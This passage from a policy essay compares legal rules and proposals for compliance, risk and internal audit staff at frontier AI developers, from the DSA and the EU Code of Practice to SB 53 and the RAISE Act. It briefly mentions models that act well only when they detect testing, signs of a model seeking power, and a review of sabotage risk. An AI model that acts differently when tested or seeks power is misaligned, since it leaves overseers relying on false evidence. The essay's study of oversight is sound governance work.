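These controls are stronger than Article 41 in that they begin before a product exists and can stop a model, whereas a DSA compliance officer can only advise and warn. Their weakness is that OpenAI wrote them and can rewrite them. It has good reasons to do so when the technology changes. The company has described its original *Preparedness Framework* as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But a company can also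 relax its own rules under commercial pressure, while it cannot abolish a function that the DSA requires.

The two systems would work better together if the compliance officers received the safety case for each model that will run ChatGPT, because they would then have much of the evidence they need for the DSA risk assessment. Neither Article 41 nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* expressly requires OpenAI to give them the safety cases.

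### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

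The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

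Article 41 would probably have made no difference for the three safety researchers. It did not yet apply to OpenAI, and it protects only the head of the compliance function from removal. Even if OpenAI had placed the researchers in a DSA compliance function, it could have dismissed them without asking the board.

Suppose instead that one of them had been the head of the compliance function, and that Article 41 had already applied. OpenAI would have needed the management body's approval for the dismissal, so the directors would have had to consider the case, and the Commission could later have asked for the records. That might have discouraged a dismissal on weak grounds. But the directors could have accepted the findings of the company's investigation and approved the removal. Article 41 would not have required them to hear the officer or consult anyone outside the company.

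Article 41 might have helped more with the dispute over METR. It gives compliance officers the job of cooperating with the Commission and supervising the external audit, so a company would find it harder to treat contact with the Commission or the auditor as misconduct in itself. The company could still object to what an officer disclosed, or how. METR is neither a regulator nor OpenAI's DSA auditor, and staff who deal with such evaluators depend on terms the company sets. OpenAI published such terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR and three other organisations and covers discussions with employees and how disputes are resolved.

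## Rules and proposals for compliance, risk and audit staff at frontier AI developers

No published proposal appears to name Article 41 of the DSA or Article 28 of the DMA as a model for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The nearest equivalents are provisions in AI law and proposals that borrow from banks, professional auditing and American government agencies. Some cover compliance or risk staff, and others cover internal audit. The two jobs need different people, because nobody can independently audit a safety process they helped run.

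### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risk, which in that law means large-scale risk from the models' capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page presents in three chapters. The text of the safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a commitment on who inside the company answers for these risks. Commitment 8 divides the work into four jobs:

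- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board in its supervisory role, or to another independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run research or products and whose work creates the risks.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate.

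The last three jobs match the three lines model, so the Code includes the internal audit that Article 41 omits. It also keeps the distinction, which the DSA dropped, between the board and the executives it oversees. But a company that assigns the jobs this way is only presumed to meet the commitment. It may choose another structure, and the Code's general wording mentions internal audit "if available".

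The Code is more specific about resources than Article 41, listing staff, money, computing power and access to information. Risk staff need computing power to run their own tests on a model. Otherwise, they have to rely on results from the team that built it.

The Code does less to protect the monitoring executive. The executive is senior enough to take part in the main decisions but may report to the chief executive, and the Code does not require the board to approve their removal. It mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", and only for people who give information to the authorities. It therefore offers little protection to a risk officer dismissed for opposing a launch internally.

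The Code applies to models on the market and to those that a company is still developing or uses only internally. Risk staff at a signatory therefore have a clear basis for asking about a model before its release, a basis that DSA compliance officers mostly lack.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

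The Commission's powers to enforce the Act against these providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The Commission can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office has sole authority to enforce these provisions, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, and may monitor whether signatories follow the Code. The Act itself does not require a risk officer or an audit team. A signatory that ignored Commitment 8 would lose an easy way of showing compliance, but would not automatically break the law.

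Much depends on how closely the AI Office scrutinises signatories. They must keep records of their key decisions on systemic risk and provide them on request. The experts who led the chapter's drafting expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, few enough for officials to study each one's records. They also recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff and opening a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protection was limited.

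### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure developers follow it. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

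The law does not define good governance practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could probably comply by describing one part-time officer who reports to the head of product.

SB 53 protects more of the staff who speak up than Article 41 does, since Article 41 covers only the head of compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes whistleblower protection as one of the law's main elements. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. But these protections concern serious dangers and breaches of the law, so they may not help an officer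 who merely thinks a test was too short.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version, summarised by the National Law Review, also required them to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The March 2026 amendments, which brought the act closer to California's law, may have removed that requirement.

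New York could still add detail, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. A similar rule for AI developers would be a small step. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both states' laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

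| | DSA, Article 41 | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from operational functions | Monitoring executive must not run research or products | Company describes its own governance | No separate function prescribed |
| Reporting line | Head reports directly to the management body | Assurance goes to the board; no line set for the monitoring executive | None set for risk staff; directors see whistleblower reports | None set |
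| Protection from removal | Management body must approve the head's removal | None | None for a particular post; whistleblower protection | None for a particular post |
| Resources | "Sufficient" | Staff, money, information and computing power | Not specified | Not specified |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding from January 2027 |

### Proposals for internal audit

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information about risk on executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed internal audit as a remedy. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are. Based on public information, Schuett found no frontier developer with such a function.

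Much of the auditors' work would concern model evaluations, the tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett gives several reasons why these might mislead a board. The company may not test for some capabilities, and a model may behave differently in the laboratory than in the world. The people who run the tests often also build the model and want to release it. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Internal auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and challenge generous readings of the results.

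They could also check whether the company keeps its promises. Several developers have committed to pausing development if their safeguards are inadequate. Since a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its commitments more than superficially.

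The third use is less conventional. An engineer might see signs that a model seeks power, but the research lead might want to release it and threaten to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the audit team, which is independent of management and can take the matter to the board without sending sensitive information outside the company.

Schuett left open how a developer would set up the function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, took up that question, partly to inform guidance on Commitment 8. They analysed four choices:

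- **What to audit.** Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the governance of decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest and delay releases most. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer, but can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies on security risks, yet left known flaws unpatched.
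- **Who does it.** A company can use employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists.
- **How often.** Yearly audits are the professional norm, but major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. The riskiest areas may need more frequent audits, and an unexpected incident may call for a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks.
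- **What auditors may see.** The options range from organisation charts to incident records, computer logs and code. Wider access improves the audit but increases the danger of leaks. A company can reduce that danger by restricting the most sensitive material to a few auditors or by limiting how long they have access.

The auditor's access to evidence probably matters most. BDO rated X's compliance function from interviews and governance documents. With only that material, an AI auditor could confirm that a safety committee exists but not that a release waited for its approval. Developers can give outsiders partial access. When the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but leaves the reviewer dependent on the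 company's answers.

### Independence from the chief executive

Access to the board is less useful if the chief executive chooses the people who have it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, identified this weakness in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from removal. Yet the board relied on this group for the information it needed to act as a check on the chief executive.

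Caputo's remedy borrows from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the agency does not depend on Congress for its funding. An AI developer could similarly protect its safety staff from removal, have the board ratify their appointments, and give their work dedicated funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

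This would go well beyond Article 41. But a company may be able to rewrite its own rules, whereas a president cannot repeal the law that protects the Federal Reserve. Caputo also acknowledges that internal power can be fragile. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Caputo concludes that outside regulation would still be necessary.

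### Regulating the company

A law requiring such staff has to define which companies it covers. Many AI bills apply once a developer has used a set amount of computing power to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the size of the company's activities is a better test. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a California bill of that year. A threshold based on spending, such as $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, would need to be revised less often.

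They also point to dangers that no rule about models would cover. A company might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, fail to notice a saboteur among its staff, or quietly remove an internal safeguard. Compliance and audit staff are well placed to watch for these dangers because their work covers the whole organisation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one duty that lawmakers could impose, but they do not endorse it. Their argument concerns which companies the law should cover, so it is not evidence that such an officer would be effective. They also suggest tests of common control, like those in banking law, to stop companies from splitting their spending between subsidiaries. A duty built on such tests could apply at the top of the group, and not only at a subsidiary in Dublin.

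### Evidence from banks

No study appears to have measured whether any of these arrangements makes an AI developer safer. The closest evidence comes from Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), which examined just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010.

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. It included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They compared the index with each bank's "tail risk", measured by the average return on its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

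Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better performance during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

Relative pay is a useful measure because a company cannot improve it by writing a better policy. An auditor deciding whether a compliance function has "sufficient authority" could learn more from the head's pay than from the document listing the head's duties.

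The study does not prove that strong risk officers caused the difference, because cautious boards may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. The results also concern losses to a bank's own shareholders, not harm to people outside the company. Ellul and Yerramilli studied risk management, so their findings provide little evidence about internal auditors or compliance officers who check legal duties.

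### Objections and replies

Management can undermine staff who are formally independent. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends complementing them with outside auditors and independent testers. Caputo's protections would help against dismissals and budget cuts. Neither remedy addresses pay in company shares, which gives a risk officer a financial stake in a successful launch. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors should be insulated from incentives tied to deployment, which would mean paying them differently from most other employees.

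Even a protected compliance function can end up producing only paperwork. Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how American employers responded to civil rights law by creating policies, offices and complaint procedures, which courts came to treat as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) found a similar pattern among privacy teams. This objection is hard to dismiss for AI developers, because SB 53 requires companies to *describe* their governance, and X's good ratings show how well a company can be rated on the strength of its documents.

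The best reply is to test what happened to the staff's warnings. BDO does not report doing this at X. For a similar reason, Gomez and colleagues propose combining governance audits with audits of the technical systems. But such tests depend on a board or regulator that wants to know the result. Schuett lists good publicity among the benefits of being the first developer with internal audit, and a company that mainly wants publicity does not need thorough tests.

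Compliance staff also need standards to check against, and few exist for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposed federal law, which would require yearly outside audits of developers' internal controls and governance. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development.

Staff can nevertheless check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right person approved a release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this "compliance assurance". The blueprint distinguishes this from judging whether the company's framework is good enough, which it would leave to the government. This division is sensible, because employees should not have the last word on whether rules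 their own company wrote are adequate.

Schuett found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. A company could also recruit from its own safety teams, but Gomez and colleagues warn that these people might audit controls they had recently designed, so they would need a cooling-off period. Each transfer would also take a researcher away from safety work. Developers could start with audits of governance, access controls and monitoring, because these rely more on ordinary auditing and security skills.

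Internal audit can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal audit could have added weeks or months if it had found serious flaws. Schuett argues that rushed releases can hurt the company too, citing the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a demonstration. That example is not very persuasive, since auditors of risk management would not necessarily have caught a factual error. A better argument is that the delay depends on what is audited. Checking who may approve a release takes little time, so a company can reserve the slower work of re-examining a model for the most dangerous cases.

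Outside checks may do more than any internal team. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the start, with a standing team like the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks. It argues that there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

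Government examiners have an advantage over compliance officers because the company cannot dismiss or promote them. But examiners need people inside the company who know where the evidence is and who recorded decisions as the company made them. Outsiders also know less about a company's systems, and sending them sensitive material creates a security risk. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore require each developer, in addition to being examined, to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework.
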